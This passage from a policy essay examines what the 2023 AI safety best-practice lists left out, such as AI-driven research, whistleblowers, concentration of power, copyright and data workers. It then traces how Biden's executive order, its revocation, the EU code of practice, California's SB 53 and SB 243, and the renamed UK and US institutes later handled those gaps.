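AI-driven AI research is another gap. If a company's models do much of the work of designing better models, progress could outpace the company's testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better algorithms double what a company can get out of its computers every year, and that the company tests for dangerous abilities every six months. The gain between tests is about 41%, so it is sensible to set the warning level low enough to allow for a gain of 50%. If AI then makes research three times as fast, the gain between tests rises to about 183%, and a model could pass both the warning level and the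 dangerous one before the next test.

The White House commitments have a gap here because the models that do this work may never reach the public. The companies promised red teaming for "all major public releases" and reports on significant public releases. Neither promise would cover a powerful model that a company used only for its own research. The British guidance covers internal use, but not AI research in particular. The survey came closest to covering AI research, with a statement that labs should assess the risks of internal uses "e.g. using models for writing code". Of the 36 people who responded to that statement, 28 agreed. One respondent also wanted labs to track and report how well their models can automate AI research.

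Both sides of the debate worry about concentration of power, as Gebru and colleagues' reply and Saeri and colleagues' panel showed. The lists' security measures are meant to keep model weights from thieves and spies, but they do much less to stop a company's leaders, or a government working with them, from using a powerful model to gain control over everyone else. Strong security might even make this easier, because fewer people would know what the model was doing.

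The survey proposes that at least two people make critical decisions about a model, and the British guidance suggests that boards approve the policy on capability scaling. Either measure could restrain a reckless executive, but not leaders who all agreed on a reckless decision. One respondent suggested controls to prevent any person or group from deploying an advanced system once the company's own governance process had found it harmful or illegal, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

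The lists also left out the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether the systems' own interests could matter morally. A respondent wanted labs to limit the harm that could result if their systems turned out to be sentient. Gebru and colleagues would probably welcome this omission, since they had objected to all talk of "digital minds". Leaving the topic out was reasonable because there was so little evidence either way in 2023.

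### The case for a short list

Defenders of the lists can say that a document about severe risks doesn't need to cover everything. Leaving out a harm doesn't imply approval of it, just as a fire code that doesn't set wages doesn't endorse low pay. Adding topics can also make serious gaps easier to miss. If a company has to report on 60 practices, it can do the 50 easy ones and advertise a high score, while the public overlooks the missing test for biological weapons. Specialists in such weapons also have no particular insight into copyright.

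Critics reply that the choice of topics sets the agenda. The three lists are about "safety", "governance" and "trustworthy AI". None has "catastrophe" in its title, and the British guidance defines safety as preventing harm from AI in general. If officials and companies treat these lists as the definition of responsible behaviour, missing topics begin to look optional. The model of rule-making that Schuett and colleagues describe supports this worry, because a topic missing from best practice may never reach the law.

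Later legislation gives some support to each side. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws aimed at catastrophes, as the critics would have predicted. But California's law also protects whistleblowers, whom all three lists left out, so omission from the 2023 lists did not always keep a topic out of legislation.

The defence works best for harms that somebody else is better placed to prevent. For example, an employer decides whether to reject an applicant because of a score, and a police force decides whether to use predictive software. The defence works much less well for data workers. A frontier developer chooses the contractor, writes the contract and can insist on decent pay and counselling, and hardly anyone else has as much influence over a labeller's job in Nairobi. The defence is also weak for electricity use, because often only the developer knows how much it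 uses. The lists could have included a line on each of these issues without trying to cover every question of justice.

Even a list devoted only to catastrophic risks should have covered whistleblowers, AI-driven research and concentration of power, because each could affect whether a catastrophe happens.

### Biden's executive order

The best evidence for the defence is that the American government covered most of the missing topics in another document. The White House called the July commitments "only a first step" and promised further action. On 30 October 2023, the day the TUC released its open letter to Rishi Sunak, President Biden signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It dealt with frontier models and many of the harms the letter raised, including biased lending, predictive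 policing and the monitoring of workers.

| Subject | What Biden ordered | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Reports to the government on training, security and red-team results | Companies, under rules due within 90 days |
| Hiring | Guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by AI | Labor Department, within a year |
| Public benefits | A plan covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human | Health department, within 180 days |
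| Policing | A report on surveillance, predictive policing and other uses, with recommended limits | Attorney general, within a year |
| Work | Principles for employers on job losses, job quality and data about workers | Labor Department, within 180 days |
| Copyright | Recommendations on matters including the use of protected works in training | Patent and Trademark Office, after a Copyright Office study |
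| Competition | Consideration of whether to use existing powers | Federal Trade Commission, with no deadline |

The reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that SB 1047 later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

Of the subjects in the table, only frontier models brought new duties for companies. On the others, Biden told officials to write something or encouraged them to consider acting. Catastrophic risk therefore got the firmest rules, even in a document that covered almost everything. Criticizing the document for this is slightly unfair, because the United States already had laws against discrimination but no comparable law on dangerous capabilities. Guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening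 software can matter a lot to a landlord who might be sued under that law.

The arrangement lasted less than 15 months. A statutory note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed three days later, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

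Trump's order also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It meant political slant, whereas the 2023 lists used "bias" to mean unfair treatment of people because of characteristics such as race or sex. A company could now conclude from the government's demand for unbiased AI that it should do less about discrimination.

The order's revocation weakens the defence that other documents will cover what a safety list omits, because those documents can be withdrawn. The companies' commitments were separate from the order and were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues. If the commitments had included a promise on labour conditions, critics could still have held the companies to it after the change of president.

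However, the revocation is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. The government dropped the reporting rules for frontier models on the same day as the instructions on civil rights, because it wanted fewer obstacles to AI of any kind.

### Gaps that later rules filled

The European Union went furthest on copyright. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter, one of three, promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data, to respect machine-readable requests not to crawl a website, and to take steps to prevent their models from reproducing protected works. They must also give copyright holders a way to complain. Separately, the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their models'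 training data.

This is far more than the half-sentence in the British guidance. But it still leaves artists to opt out instead of requiring companies to ask them, and opting out doesn't affect models already trained on their work. Companies could also choose which chapters to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any. Both still have to obey the Act, but xAI's choice shows how easily a company can accept the part of an agenda about catastrophic risk and decline the rest.

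The code also made some progress on energy. Companies that sign its transparency chapter record how much energy they used to train a model, but the figure is for regulators, not the public.

California's SB 53 partly filled the gap on whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. SB 53 does not protect a data labeller working for a contractor abroad, and an engineer who discovered that a model discriminated against disabled applicants would have to rely on California's general employment law.

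The same law requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which closes part of the loophole in the White House commitments. Companies had already begun to act on AI-driven research. Google DeepMind included it in its first safety framework in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement one of the three dangers it tracks. Both approaches rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, so the central method of the 2023 lists proved useful for a danger they barely mentioned.

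California regulated AI companions in a separate law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue, which makes SB 243 one of the few later rules to provide the redress that the lists lacked. Legislators passed it as a consumer law, not as a frontier safety law. That supports the defenders' view that a separate law can deal with a separate harm, though this one passed only after families had sued over children's deaths.

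In 2025, Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models and let some of them end abusive conversations, so at least one company had begun to take the question of moral status seriously. The clearest remaining gap was the pay and conditions of data workers, which the European code, SB 53 and SB 243 do not cover.

### Where attention shrank

The British government explicitly narrowed its focus when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications (Kyle, 2025). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) quotes the government's statement that the institute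 "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In 2023 the government promised that the institute would examine bias and disinformation. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, which may be a fair description of most of its work. Kyle also maintained that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If so, either the institute had never done much about bias or the official statement was wrong. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had commented on the 2023 guidance, was among the experts who objected.

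The institute stopped covering unfair treatment by lawful organisations, such as employers, lenders and government departments. It is easier for a government to oppose criminals and uncontrolled AI than its own benefits system. The change doesn't fit neatly into a contest between present and future harms, because the institute kept fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, as well as the most speculative danger. In a ministerial statement on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

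The United States followed a similar course. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI plan the following month, the Trump administration called for testing frontier models for national security risks and for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. By then both governments had kept the tests for weapons and hacking but dropped much of what the ethics critics wanted included with them.

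The 2023 lists left out military use, and the new emphasis on security made this their most awkward omission. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* drew attention to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, at a time when large AI companies were announcing their own national security work. It warned that frontier models have weaknesses that attackers could exploit, which makes them a risk to the armed forces that adopt them. The lists covered whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon, but not what would happen if an army relied on the model. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle that question either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.
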